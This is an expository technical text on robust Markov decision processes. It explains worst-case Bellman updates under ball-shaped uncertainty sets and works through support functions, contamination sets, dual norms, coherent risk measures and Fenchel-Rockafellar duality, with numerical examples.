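# Support functions and Fenchel-Rockafellar duality for worst-case expected values under ball-constrained model uncertainty

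## The worst-case step in a robust Bellman update

Robust dynamic programming is a method for choosing actions over time when the decision maker has a probabilistic model of the world but does not fully trust it. Wherever the ordinary method computes an expected value, the robust one computes the lowest expected value among all models close to the estimated one. Finding that lowest value is a small optimisation problem, and a single calculation may involve solving hundreds of thousands of such problems. Convex duality, the theory that pairs a minimisation problem with a maximisation problem of equal value, often reduces each one to an explicit formula or a search over one number.

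### The ordinary update

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of repeated decisions with uncertain results. At each step the decision maker observes a state s, picks an action a, collects a reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For fixed s and a, they form a vector p in the probability simplex, the set of vectors with non-negative entries that sum to one. A policy π assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to every state. A discount factor 0 ≤ γ < 1 multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, and the value function of a policy gives the expected sum of discounted rewards starting from each state.

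The best achievable value function v* satisfies the Bellman equation:

v*(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v*(s′) ]

The sum over next states is the expected value of the next state, usually written pᵀv. Since v* appears on both sides of the equation, value iteration finds it by successive approximation. It starts from any guess v, evaluates the right-hand side, and repeats with the result as the new guess. One evaluation of the right-hand side is a Bellman update, and one pass over all states is a sweep. The guesses converge to v*, and the maximising action in each state then gives an optimal policy.

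### Why an estimated model calls for caution

This assumes that the decision maker knows p. In practice p is usually estimated from counts. An analyst observes trials of action a in state s and sets p̂(s′) to the fraction that ended in s′. With few trials, these estimates can be far from p. Iyengar (2002) observed in *Robust dynamic programming* that practitioners ignored these errors and optimised as if the estimates were exact, although the optimal policy is quite sensitive to changes in the transition probabilities. Maximising over actions makes the problem worse because it tends to select actions whose values are overestimated.

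In a standard control benchmark, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and the run ends when the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track. Wiesemann, in *Robust and Data-Driven Markov Decision Processes*, reports that runs lasted 32.67 seconds with a policy from an accurate model on a grid of 50,625 states, but only 4.68 seconds when the transition probabilities were estimated from data. A robust policy raised this to 15.76 seconds. Coarsening the grid to 10,000 states, which introduces modelling error rather than estimation error, reduced runs to 2.45 seconds, and a robust policy raised them to 15.77 seconds.

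A robust policy can lose value when the estimated model is correct. Iyengar measured this loss on stopping problems, in which the decision maker chooses at every step between collecting a reward and continuing at a cost. Under the estimated model, the robust policy, built to guard against every model in a 95% confidence region, had roughly 15% less value than the ordinary policy. Its worst-case value was more than two and a half times the ordinary policy's. The worst-case comparison somewhat favours the robust policy, since that policy is chosen to maximise worst-case value, and Iyengar called these experiments quite preliminary.

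### The robust update

Call the estimated probabilities p̂, together with the estimated rewards, the nominal model. Around p̂ the analyst draws an uncertainty set U(s,a), which some papers call an ambiguity set, containing every transition distribution that seems plausible for that state and action. Most often the set is a ball: all distributions within a given distance of p̂, the distance being the radius. The robust Bellman update is then

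(Tv)(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ · min over p in U(s,a) of pᵀv ]

We can picture the minimum as the move of an adversary who sees the chosen action and then selects the transition distribution in U(s,a) that is worst for the decision maker. The adversary is a device for reasoning about error, and the environment need not be hostile. A distribution that solves this inner minimisation is a worst-case model. If U(s,a) contains only p̂, the update reduces to the ordinary Bellman update.

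Errors in the rewards are much easier to handle than errors in the transition probabilities. If r(s,a) may be off by at most α, the worst case is r(s,a) − α for every v. The worst transition distribution changes with v, so the adversary must solve for it again after every sweep.

Suppose a state-action pair has three possible next states, with nominal model p̂ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and current values v = (10, 6, 2). The nominal expectation is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.2. Now suppose an adversary can move up to 0.1 of probability between next states. Moving an amount δ from state i to state j changes the expectation by δ(vⱼ − vᵢ), so the adversary does the most damage by moving the full 0.1 from the state worth 10 to the state worth 2, which lowers the expectation by 8 per unit moved. The worst-case model is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and its expectation is 4 + 1.8 + 0.6 = 6.4.

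The transfer in this example changes two entries by 0.1 each, so the absolute changes add up to 0.2. The same set is therefore a ball of radius 0.1 in total variation distance and of radius 0.2 in the 1-norm, a factor of two that is easy to miss when comparing papers. The first state also held enough probability for the whole transfer. If it had held only 0.05, the adversary would have had to take the rest from the state worth 6, at a loss of 4 per unit.

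The difference can change the decision. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, this action's score is 1 + 0.9 × 7.2 = 7.48 under the ordinary update and 6.76 under the robust update. Suppose a second action has the same reward, a nominal expectation of 7.0, and so much data behind it that its uncertainty set is practically a single point. Its score is 7.3 under either update, so the decision maker would choose the first action under the ordinary update but switch to the second under the robust update.

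### What rectangularity buys

The robust update treats each state-action pair as a separate problem, and this needs justification. What the decision maker cares about is the expected discounted reward over the whole future, in the worst case over entire models:

max over policies π of min over models P of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here the adversary picks the transition distributions for all states and actions together. The minimum splits into a separate problem for each state-action pair under (s,a)-rectangularity, which means that the set of admissible models is the Cartesian product of the sets U(s,a). The adversary's choice for one pair then does not restrict its choice for any other.

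Iyengar justifies the split by fixing a policy and letting p be the distribution the adversary picks now and Q all the later picks. The adversary minimises r + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′; Q) jointly over p and Q, where V(s′; Q) is the reward still to come from s′. By rectangularity, the choice of p does not restrict Q, and a single Q can be the worst for every next state s′ at once. Since the weights p(s′) are non-negative, the minimum over Q moves inside the sum, where it turns each V(s′; Q) into the worst-case value of s′. This leaves a minimisation over p alone, of the form pᵀv.

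A rectangular set may contain models that nobody believes in. Suppose one action reaches a good state with an unknown probability ξ between 0.3 and 0.7, and another action reaches it with probability 1 − ξ. Both probabilities cannot be 0.3 at once, but a rectangular set allows it, and the robust update evaluates both actions at their worst case. This is hard to avoid. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) notes that for general sets, computing the worst case of even a fixed policy is NP-hard. It also cites a 2024 result of Grand-Clément and coauthors that rectangularity, by state and action or by state alone, is essentially the only structure that permits dynamic programming without further restrictions on the rewards.

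Rectangularity also lets the adversary choose a new distribution at every visit to the same state and action, whereas the true probabilities may be unknown but fixed. Iyengar proved that this extra freedom does not increase the worst-case loss of a stationary policy, which applies the same rule at every visit, because the adversary's best reply to an unchanging rule is itself unchanging. The result does not extend to policies that learn as they go, and Iyengar points out that stationary policies are no longer optimal against an adversary that must keep the same distributions throughout.

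The idea of playing against nature is older than the term rectangularity. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, posed the unknown-probability problem as a game and gave variants of policy iteration for the pessimistic and optimistic cases. Iyengar objected that this early work used polytopes as uncertainty sets without explaining how to build them from data, and that no one had shown the pessimistic procedure to converge. He and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui took up both matters some thirty years later. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui derived the sets from statistical likelihood. They minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, so their adversary maximises, and they write the inner problem as a support function, the largest value of a linear function over a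 set. Iyengar borrowed the term rectangularity from the economists Epstein and Schneider and built the theory on that property. He objected that Nilim and El Ghaoui's first report, from 2002, gave the recursion without showing that it yields the true robust value. In their later paper, they state the result as a theorem and refer to a longer report for the proof.

Researchers in the field usually cite the journal versions, Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) later used a recorded history of states and actions to construct a region that contains the true parameters with probability 1 − β. They then computed a policy that does at least as well as its worst-case value with the same confidence.

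### Why repeated updates converge

Value iteration works for ordinary MDPs because the Bellman update is a γ-contraction, which means that applying it to two value functions u and v multiplies the distance between them by at most γ. The distance is their largest gap in any state, ‖u − v‖∞. The robust update is also a γ-contraction, provided that every vector in every uncertainty set is a probability distribution.

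Fix a state and an action, and let q be a worst-case model for v, so that qᵀv = min pᵀv. Since q is also available to the adversary facing u, min pᵀu ≤ qᵀu. Subtracting gives

min pᵀu − min pᵀv ≤ qᵀu − qᵀv = Σ q(s′)(u(s′) − v(s′)) ≤ ‖u − v‖∞

The last step holds because the entries of q are non-negative and sum to one, so the sum is a weighted average of gaps and cannot exceed the largest gap. Exchanging u and v gives the same bound on the difference with the opposite sign. The reward cancels, and discounting multiplies the bound by γ. Taking the maximum over actions does not increase the bound, because if two lists of numbers differ by at most c entry by entry, their maxima also differ by at most c. Therefore ‖Tu − Tv‖∞ ≤ γ‖u − v‖∞.

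The proof does not require the set to be convex or the distance to take any particular form. If no distribution attains the minimum, the proof can use a q that comes within ε of it and then let ε go to zero. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, T has exactly one fixed point v, and value iteration converges to it from any starting guess. With γ = 0.9, twenty-two sweeps reduce the error at least tenfold. Iyengar showed that this fixed point is the robust optimal value and that the decision maker loses nothing by using only deterministic policies.

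The argument requires non-negativity. Suppose the adversary's only option were q = (1.0, 0.2, −0.2), which sums to one but is not a distribution. If u exceeds v by 1 in the first two states and falls short by 1 in the third, then qᵀ(u − v) = 1.4, so at γ = 0.9 the update increases a gap of 1 to 1.26. This matters in practice because dropping the constraint p ≥ 0 is a common way to get a simpler formula. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by requiring radii small enough that every vector in the ball is a valid distribution.

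### The cost of the inner minimisation

Because the robust update is a contraction, it needs about as many sweeps as the ordinary update, so almost all the extra computation is within each sweep. For every state-action pair, a robust sweep solves a minimisation over a vector with one entry per state, whereas an ordinary sweep only computes a weighted average.

In Iyengar's timing experiments with 500 states and 10 actions, each sweep of the robust method contained 5,000 inner minimisations. The robust method needed about 152 sweeps and the ordinary one about 154, so a single robust run solved some 760,000 inner problems. It took between 8 and 9 seconds, against 4.7 for the ordinary method. It was this fast only because Iyengar had a special procedure for his sets, which sorts the entries of v and then finds the exact minimum in a single pass. A general-purpose solver that needed ten milliseconds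 per problem would have taken more than two hours. Even with the special procedure, the gap widened as the problems grew. With 2,000 states, the robust method took 650 seconds and the ordinary one 136.

Other algorithms must also solve the inner problem. Policy iteration alternates between computing the worst-case value of the current policy and improving its actions. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) analyses this method and counts the computation for the inner minimisations in two separate terms, one for evaluation and one for improvement. Evaluation repeatedly needs the minimum for one action per state, while improvement needs it for every state-action pair.

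The amount of computation that robustness adds therefore depends on how fast one can minimise pᵀv over U(s,a). Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2020), in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, wrote that the added computation severely limited the size of problem that robust methods could handle. Nilim and El Ghaoui's sets reduce the minimisation to a bisection search over one variable, so they could say that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost". In their 2026 paper, Ho and colleagues report methods several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, even for the harder sets in which a state's actions share one budget. These methods are all fast because the objective is linear in p, v stays fixed throughout the minimisation, and only the shape of U(s,a) differs from one kind of uncertainty to the next.

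## Support functions and the adversary's best response

Everything about the uncertainty set that affects the inner minimum is contained in one function from convex geometry. The support function of a set U, evaluated at a vector y, is

σ_U(y) = max over u in U of uᵀy

The support function σ_U(y) measures how far U extends in the direction y. Suppose y has length one, and a flat wall perpendicular to y slides towards U from far away on the side y points to. When the wall first touches U, its signed distance from the origin is σ_U(y). All of U then lies on one side of the wall, and the points of contact are the maximisers. If y is longer, σ_U(y) is this distance multiplied by the length of y.

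If U is a single point a, the support function is aᵀy. If U is the probability simplex, the support function is the largest entry of y, because a weighted average of the entries cannot exceed the largest one and equals it when all the weight is on that entry.

### The two minus signs

The adversary minimises, whereas a support function maximises. Minimising a number is the same as maximising its negative and then changing the sign back:

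min over p in U of pᵀv = −max over p in U of pᵀ(−v) = −σ_U(−v)

The inner minus sign makes the maximisation find the lowest expected value, and the outer one restores the sign of the answer. In the three-state example, v = (10, 6, 2) and U is the total variation ball of radius 0.1. The largest value of pᵀ(−v) is −6.4, so the inner minimum is 6.4. Without the minus signs, the result is the best case, σ_U(v) = 8.0, reached by moving 0.1 of probability from the state with value 2 to the state with value 10. Iyengar uses the same identity in reverse, to compute optimistic values with the procedures he developed for the worst case.

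Papers that minimise costs need neither minus sign, because the recursion adds σ(v) to the immediate cost. Nilim and El Ghaoui used this convention when they brought the term "support function" into robust MDPs. Iyengar wrote the same quantity as the lowest expected value over a set. *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (Roy, Xu and Pokutta, 2017) carried the name, the notation and the robust Bellman theorem into reinforcement learning, where the decision maker learns from samples. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Wang and Zou, 2021) and *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) follow the same cost convention. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) maximises rewards, so its formulas contain both minus signs.

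The term "support function" is easy to confuse with others. The support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability, which for p̂ is all three states, and is unrelated to σ. In convex analysis, the indicator function of a set, which Derman and colleagues call the characteristic function, is 0 on the set and +∞ outside it. It takes a model p as its argument, while the support function takes a vector of values. The convex conjugate, introduced in the next section, turns one function into the other. A support function is not in general a norm, because a norm is never negative and has the same value at y and −y, whereas here σ_U(v) = 8.0 and σ_U(−v) = −6.4.

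### Shifting, scaling and adding sets

Write each model in U as p = p̂ + d, and let D be the set of allowed deviations d. Since (p̂ + d)ᵀy = p̂ᵀy + dᵀy, and the first term does not depend on d, shifting a set by p̂ adds p̂ᵀy to its support function. With the minus signs in place, this becomes

min over p in U of pᵀv = p̂ᵀv − σ_D(−v)

The robust value is the nominal expectation minus a penalty (7.2 − 0.8 in the example). The penalty is never negative if p̂ belongs to U, because the adversary can choose d = 0.

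Roy and colleagues rely on this split because they have no explicit p̂, only a simulator that draws next states from it. The simulator's samples estimate the first term, and the support function of a confidence region gives the correction. However, D depends on p̂. The entries of a deviation must sum to zero, and no entry can fall below −p̂(s′), since that would make a probability negative. Because they don't know p̂, Roy and colleagues drop the lower limits and prove that this raises the support function by at most β‖v‖∞, where β is the largest 1-norm distance from a point of the enlarged set to the nearest point of the true one.

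The lower limits on the probabilities matter when the ball is large. With a total variation radius of 0.7, the adversary can empty the first state and take 0.2 from the second, which gives the model (0, 0.1, 0.9) and an expectation of 2.4. Without the lower limits, it would take all 0.7 from the first state and reach (−0.2, 0.3, 0.9), which gives 1.6. No distribution can have an expectation of 1.6, because the worst state is worth 2.

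Multiplying every deviation d by c ≥ 0 multiplies the support function by c, since (cd)ᵀy = c(dᵀy). Doubling the radius of a ball therefore doubles the penalty, until the ball reaches the edge of the simplex. In the example, the penalty grows in proportion to the radius up to 0.5, where it is 4.0. At 0.7 it is 4.8, whereas proportional growth would give 5.6. Similarly, σ_U(cy) = cσ_U(y), so measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars multiplies every worst-case value by 100.

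The sum of two sets A and B is the set of all a + b with a in A and b in B. Since (a + b)ᵀy = aᵀy + bᵀy and a and b can be chosen independently, the support function of the sum is σ_A(y) + σ_B(y). Support functions are also subadditive in the vector, meaning that σ_U(y + z) ≤ σ_U(y) + σ_U(z), because on the left the same u must be used for both y and z. Enlarging a set never lowers its support function, so it never raises the worst-case expected value.

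### Contamination

These rules already solve the inner problem for one popular uncertainty set. A contamination set with parameter R contains all mixtures of the nominal model and an arbitrary distribution:

U = { (1 − R)p̂ + Rq : q any distribution over the states }

With probability 1 − R the next state comes from the nominal model, and with probability R the adversary picks it freely. Wang and Zou adapted the idea from Peter Huber's work of 1965 on robust statistical detection. The set is the sum of the single point (1 − R)p̂ and the simplex scaled by R. The support function of the simplex at −v is the largest entry of −v, which is −min v. Adding the two parts and changing the sign gives

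min over p in U of pᵀv = (1 − R) p̂ᵀv + R · min v

With R = 0.1, the example gives 0.9 × 7.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.68. The worst-case model is (0.45, 0.27, 0.28).

The contamination set lies inside the total variation ball of radius R, because its deviations from p̂ are R(q − p̂) and the total variation distance between q and p̂ is at most 1. The ball is therefore the more conservative choice, since a larger set gives the adversary more options. Wang and Zou note the inclusion but conclude that the ball is less conservative. In the example, the worst-case expected value is 6.4 over the ball and 6.68 over the contamination set. The adversary in the ball can take its 0.1 of probability entirely from the best state, whereas contamination takes it from all states in proportion to their nominal probabilities, including 0.02 from the worst state itself.

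Contamination also takes very little computation, because min v is the same for every state and action and has to be computed only once per sweep. In Iyengar's 500-state experiment, one search through the values would replace all 5,000 inner minimisations of a sweep.

If the same R applies to every state and action, the method is closer to an ordinary one than it looks. The robust Bellman equation becomes

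v(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ(1 − R) p̂ᵀv ] + γR · min v

The last term is the same in every state, so the equation is that of an ordinary MDP with discount factor γ(1 − R) and a constant added to all rewards. The constant does not change which policy is optimal. Guarding against 10% contamination at γ = 0.9 therefore produces the same policy as solving the nominal model with discount factor 0.81. An analyst who wants to penalise poorly estimated actions more than well-estimated ones has to let R vary across actions.

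### Norm balls and dual norms

The most common way to limit deviations is to bound their norm. Let B be the ball of all vectors x with ‖x‖ ≤ α. The dual norm of y, written ‖y‖_*, is by definition the largest value of xᵀy over the ball of radius 1. By the scaling rule,

σ_B(y) = α‖y‖_*

For the p-norms, Hölder's inequality identifies the dual. It states that xᵀy ≤ ‖x‖_p ‖y‖_q whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1, so no x in the ball can do better than α‖y‖_q. The bound is attained by the vector with entries

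xᵢ = α · sign(yᵢ) · |yᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖y‖_q^(q−1)

The maximiser has p-norm exactly α, because (q − 1)p = q, and its inner product with y is α‖y‖_q. The 2-norm is its own dual, and the maximiser over a 2-norm ball points along y. The 1-norm and the largest absolute entry, ‖·‖∞, are dual to each other. Over a 1-norm ball, a maximiser puts the whole budget α on a coordinate where |y_i| is largest.

This formula does not yet solve the inner problem, because the ball B contains deviations that do not sum to zero. In the example, the total variation ball has radius 0.2 in the 1-norm, so the formula gives a penalty of 0.2 × 10 = 2, but the correct penalty is 0.8. The formula's maximiser is (−0.2, 0, 0), which removes probability from the best state without adding it to another. Adding 100 to every value would raise the penalty to 22, although adding a constant to every value cannot change the harm from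 uncertain transitions. Derman and colleagues state their result for balls without the sum constraint, so their penalty for transition errors contains the norm of v itself. Restricting the ball to deviations that sum to zero replaces that norm with a measure of how much v varies between states, derived in the later section on norm balls. Errors in rewards have no such constraint, so the formula is exact for them.

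### The worst-case model as a slope

An algorithm may need the worst-case model as well as the worst-case value. Such a model exists whenever U is compact (closed and bounded), because a continuous function attains its maximum on a compact set. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses this fact to replace the supremum in the robust update with a maximum.

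Let φ(v) be the worst-case value min pᵀv, and let q be a worst-case model at v. At any other vector w, the adversary could still choose q, so

φ(w) ≤ qᵀw = φ(v) + qᵀ(w − v)

If q is a worst-case model for v, the linear function with slope q touches φ at v and never lies below it. The proof that the robust update is a contraction started from the same fact. Substituting y = −v and z = −w gives σ_U(z) ≥ σ_U(y) + qᵀ(z − y), which means that q is a subgradient of σ_U at −v. Subgradients generalise gradients to convex functions with corners. When U is compact and convex, the subgradients of σ_U at −v are exactly the worst-case models. This is a case of Danskin's theorem, which gives the derivative of a function defined as a maximum. Where there is only one worst-case model, φ is differentiable and that model is its gradient.

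In the example, the worst-case model in the total variation ball is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). If the value of the third state rises from 2 to 2.1, the worst-case value should rise by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and direct calculation gives 4 + 1.8 + 0.63 = 6.43. The adversary may respond to a change in v by choosing a different model, but for small changes this response has no first-order effect on the worst-case value.

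The worst-case model may not be unique when states have equal values. Suppose the second state is also worth 10, so that v = (10, 10, 2). The nominal expectation is 8.4, and moving 0.1 to the last state lowers it to 7.6, whichever of the two best states the adversary takes it from. The models (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) are both worst cases, and so is every mixture of them. If the value of the first state rises by a small ε, the adversary takes all the probability from the first state, and the worst-case value rises by 0.4ε. If it falls by ε, the adversary takes from the second state, and the worst-case value falls by 0.5ε. As a function of the first state's value, the worst-case value therefore has a corner at 10, where its slopes, 0.4 and 0.5, are the smallest and largest first entries among the worst-case models.

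Under contamination, a tie between best states has no effect. The worst-case model is always (1 − R)p̂ plus mass R on a state of lowest value, so it is unique unless two states tie for worst. In all of these cases the worst-case value is unique, though two programs can correctly return different worst-case models for the same problem. Only a method that follows the gradient has to account for the corner, where the worst-case value is not differentiable.

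### Finite lists of scenarios

An analyst may list a few plausible models instead of using a ball. Nilim and El Ghaoui noted that with K models for each state and action, the robust update takes K times as much computation as the ordinary one, since the analyst can try every model. Such a list does not contain the mixtures of its members, so it is not the convex set that convex duality needs.

A set U has the same support function as its closed convex hull, the smallest closed convex set that contains it. If u is a weighted average of points in U, then uᵀy is the same weighted average of their scores, so it cannot exceed the supremum of the scores over U. Limits of such points cannot exceed it either. Suppose the list contains the models p̂ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). Their expectations are 7.2, 6.4 and 6.8, and no mixture has an expectation below 6.4. The hull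 adds new worst-case models only when listed models tie for the lowest expectation, and the new ones are mixtures of the tied models.

This answers Iyengar's objection to Nilim and El Ghaoui's first report, that their recursion required convex sets. He called this assumption very restrictive and gave a finite list as his example. For the inner minimum, assuming convexity loses no generality. In any case, Nilim and El Ghaoui's conference paper requires only that the sets lie in the simplex, and the journal version, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), explicitly allows nonconvex sets.

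The support function σ_U determines the closed convex hull of U, which consists of exactly those x that satisfy xᵀy ≤ σ_U(y) for every y. Two uncertainty sets therefore give the same worst case for every v only if their closed convex hulls are the same.

### From penalties back to sets

A support function f is subadditive and positively homogeneous, meaning that f(cy) = cf(y) for c ≥ 0. Conversely, every finite function with these two properties is the support function of some compact convex set.

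The proof constructs U as the set of all x with xᵀz ≤ f(z) for all z, so σ_U ≤ f by definition. Equality holds if, for each y, some g in U satisfies gᵀy = f(y). The two properties make f convex, and a finite convex function has a subgradient at every point, so for each y there is a g with f(z) ≥ f(y) + gᵀ(z − y) for all z. Setting z = 0 gives gᵀy ≥ f(y), and setting z = 2y gives gᵀy ≤ f(y), so gᵀy = f(y). The inequality then reduces to f(z) ≥ gᵀz for all z, so g belongs to U.

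This result connects robust decision making with the theory of financial risk. In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed a set of axioms for sensible measures of risk and called the measures that satisfy them coherent. In the version for rewards that Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses, a coherent risk measure ρ assigns a score to a random reward and satisfies four conditions:

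- A reward that is at least as high in every outcome has at least as high a score.
- Adding a certain amount c to the reward adds c to the score.
- The score of a mixture of two rewards is at least the same mixture of their scores.
- Multiplying the reward by a non-negative number multiplies the score by the same number.

Grand-Clément's notes include the theorem that, with finitely many outcomes, every such ρ is the lowest expected value over some compact convex set of distributions. We can prove it with the converse above. Let v be the reward vector, with one entry per outcome, and let f(y) = −ρ(−y). The last two conditions make f positively homogeneous and subadditive, so f = σ_U for some set U. Then ρ(v) = −σ_U(−v), which is the minimum of uᵀv over u in U.

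The other two conditions place U inside the simplex. If some u in U had a negative entry, a reward of 1 in that outcome and 0 elsewhere would have a negative score, even though it is never worse than a reward of 0 in every outcome, whose score is 0. A reward of 1 in every outcome must have a score of 1, so the entries of each u sum to at least one, and a reward of −1 in every outcome must have a score of −1, so they sum to at most one.

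Expectation under p̂ corresponds to the set containing only p̂, and the lowest possible reward corresponds to the whole simplex. The contamination formula is a weighted average of the two. A formula that ignores the non-negativity of probabilities can violate the first condition. For example, if the set contains the vector (1.0, 0.2, −0.2) from the previous section, raising the value in the third state can lower the score. If a measure satisfies every condition except the last, the adversary may choose any distribution but incurs a penalty that depends on the choice. In one such measure, the penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which a later section covers.

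A planner can apply a coherent risk measure at every step, to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Grand-Clément shows that this is equivalent to an (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP, provided that the measure depends only on the current state and action. Applying the measure once, to the total reward, generally gives a much harder problem. The adversary's distributions may then depend on the history, and its constraints link different states and times. For conditional value at risk, the average over a worst fraction of outcomes, the constraints limit a product of probability ratios along the whole path.

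Applying the worst case at each step restores dynamic programming, but the score then depends on how the uncertainty unfolds. Suppose the decision maker wins a prize of 1 with probability 0.25, with no discounting, and the score uses contamination with R = 0.1. If a single draw decides the prize, the score is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. If two fair coin tosses must both come up heads, the score after one head is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the score at the start is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.2025. The chance of winning is the same, but the score is lower because the adversary can interfere twice. Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general assumptions, the only coherent measures free of this effect are the plain expectation and the lowest possible reward.

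## Fenchel-Rockafellar duality applied to the inner minimisation

The rules in the previous section give the support function of a set that has been shifted, scaled or added to another, but the uncertainty set of a typical robust update is the intersection of the probability simplex and a ball centred at p̂. The support function of the simplex at y is the largest entry of y, and that of the ball is p̂ᵀy plus the radius times the dual norm of y. The smaller of these two values is an upper bound on the support function of the intersection, but usually a loose one. Fenchel-Rockafellar duality shows how to combine the two support functions to get the exact value.

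### The convex conjugate

The convex conjugate of a function f is the function

f*(y) = max over x of [ xᵀy − f(x) ]

If x is a list of quantities to produce, f(x) the cost of producing them and y the list of prices, then f*(y) is the largest possible profit. For a single quantity with cost f(x) = x²/2, the best choice is x = y, and the profit is y²/2. Where no x attains the maximum, the definition uses the supremum, which may be +∞. The function f can express a constraint by taking the value +∞ at every x that violates it, since the maximum is never attained at such a point.

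To dualise the inner minimisation, we need the conjugates of two kinds of function. The conjugate of a linear function f(x) = cᵀx at y is the supremum of xᵀ(y − c) over x. This is 0 if y = c. Otherwise it is +∞, because xᵀ(y − c) grows without bound as x moves in the direction y − c.

The other function is the indicator of a set U, which is 0 on U and +∞ outside it. Subtracting the indicator from xᵀy changes nothing on U and gives −∞ elsewhere, so the conjugate is the largest value of xᵀy over x in U, which is the support function σ_U(y).

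Conjugating again turns σ_U into the indicator of the closed convex hull of U. As the previous section noted, the hull consists of the points x with xᵀy ≤ σ_U(y) for every y. At these points the largest value of xᵀy − σ_U(y) is 0, attained at y = 0. At any other x, the difference is positive for some y, and scaling up that y makes it arbitrarily large.

Since f*(y) is the maximum of xᵀy − f(x) over all x, it is at least as large as xᵀy − f(x) for every x. This gives Fenchel's inequality, f(x) + f*(y) ≥ xᵀy for all x and y.

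### The theorem and its condition

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, the conference paper that preceded the 2023 article by Derman, Men and colleagues, quote the duality theorem from a textbook by Borwein and Lewis. It concerns two convex functions f and g and a matrix A. Both functions must be proper, meaning that they are finite somewhere and never −∞. The domain of a function, written dom, is the set where it is finite. If 0 lies in the core of dom g − A dom f, then

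min over x of [ f(x) + g(Ax) ] = max over y of [ −f*(−Aᵀy) − g*(y) ]

Half of this result, weak duality, requires no conditions on f and g, not even convexity. Fenchel's inequality gives f(x) + f*(−Aᵀy) ≥ −(Ax)ᵀy and g(Ax) + g*(y) ≥ (Ax)ᵀy. The right-hand sides cancel when we add the two inequalities, so f(x) + g(Ax) ≥ −f*(−Aᵀy) − g*(y) for every x and y. Any y therefore gives a lower bound on the minimum.

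The core condition, that 0 is in the core of dom g − A dom f, guarantees that the best lower bound equals the minimum and that some y attains it. The set dom g − A dom f contains every difference between a point that g allows and a point Ax with x allowed by f, so if it contains 0, some x satisfies both constraints. A point x is in the core of a set C if, for every direction d, all sufficiently short steps from x along d stay in C. So 0 is in the core if dom g and A dom f still meet after a small shift of one of them in any direction. Derman and colleagues define the core in a footnote, where they require only that x + td be in C for some small enough t. Their definition needs t to be positive, since t = 0 would satisfy it for every point of C.

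The left side is also written as a minimum, but the theorem does not guarantee that any x attains it. With f(x) = eˣ and g = 0, the infimum is 0 and no x attains it. This problem cannot arise in the robust update, because the uncertainty set is compact.

### Checking the condition for a ball

To apply the theorem, let f(p) = vᵀp on the probability simplex and +∞ elsewhere, let g be the indicator of the ball of radius β around p̂ in some norm, and let A be the identity matrix. Then f(p) + g(p) equals vᵀp for distributions in the ball and +∞ for all other vectors, so minimising it over all vectors is the inner minimisation.

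The core condition holds whenever the radius β is positive. Take any direction d ≠ 0 and any t between 0 and β/‖d‖. The vector p̂ + td is in the ball and p̂ is in the simplex, so their difference, td, is in dom g − dom f. The argument also works when p̂ has zero entries, which happens when p̂ is estimated from counts and some states have not yet been observed.

If β = 0, the core condition fails because the entries of every difference p̂ − p sum to zero, so any nonzero step along (1, 1, 1) leaves the set of differences. The two sides of the theorem are still equal, as the choice y = −v will show, so the core condition is sufficient but not necessary.

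The condition can also fail for a ball whose centre is not a distribution. With two states, the 2-norm ball of radius 1/√2 around the origin touches the simplex only at (0.5, 0.5). For v = (1, 0) the minimum is 0.5. No y attains this value in the dual, although the dual objective at y = (ω − 1, ω), which is ω − √((ω − ½)² + ¼), approaches it as ω grows. A program searching for the best y would therefore let y grow without bound. This cannot happen with a ball of positive radius centred on a distribution.

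### The dual, line by line

The conjugate of f at a vector z is the largest value of pᵀz − pᵀv over the simplex, which is the largest entry of z − v. The theorem needs −f*(−y):

−f*(−y) = −max over i of (−yᵢ − vᵢ) = min over i of (vᵢ + yᵢ)

The conjugate of g is the support function of the ball:

g*(y) = p̂ᵀy + β‖y‖_*

Putting both into the theorem gives

min pᵀv = max over y of [ min over i of (vᵢ + yᵢ) − p̂ᵀy − β‖y‖_* ]

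We can also show directly that each y gives a lower bound. For any y, the expected value splits into pᵀv = pᵀ(v + y) − pᵀy. Since p is a distribution, pᵀ(v + y) is at least the smallest entry of v + y. Since p is within β of p̂, pᵀy is at most p̂ᵀy + β‖y‖_*. The first bound uses only the simplex and the second uses only the ball, so we never have to work with their intersection. By the theorem, the best y gives a lower bound equal to the worst-case expected value.

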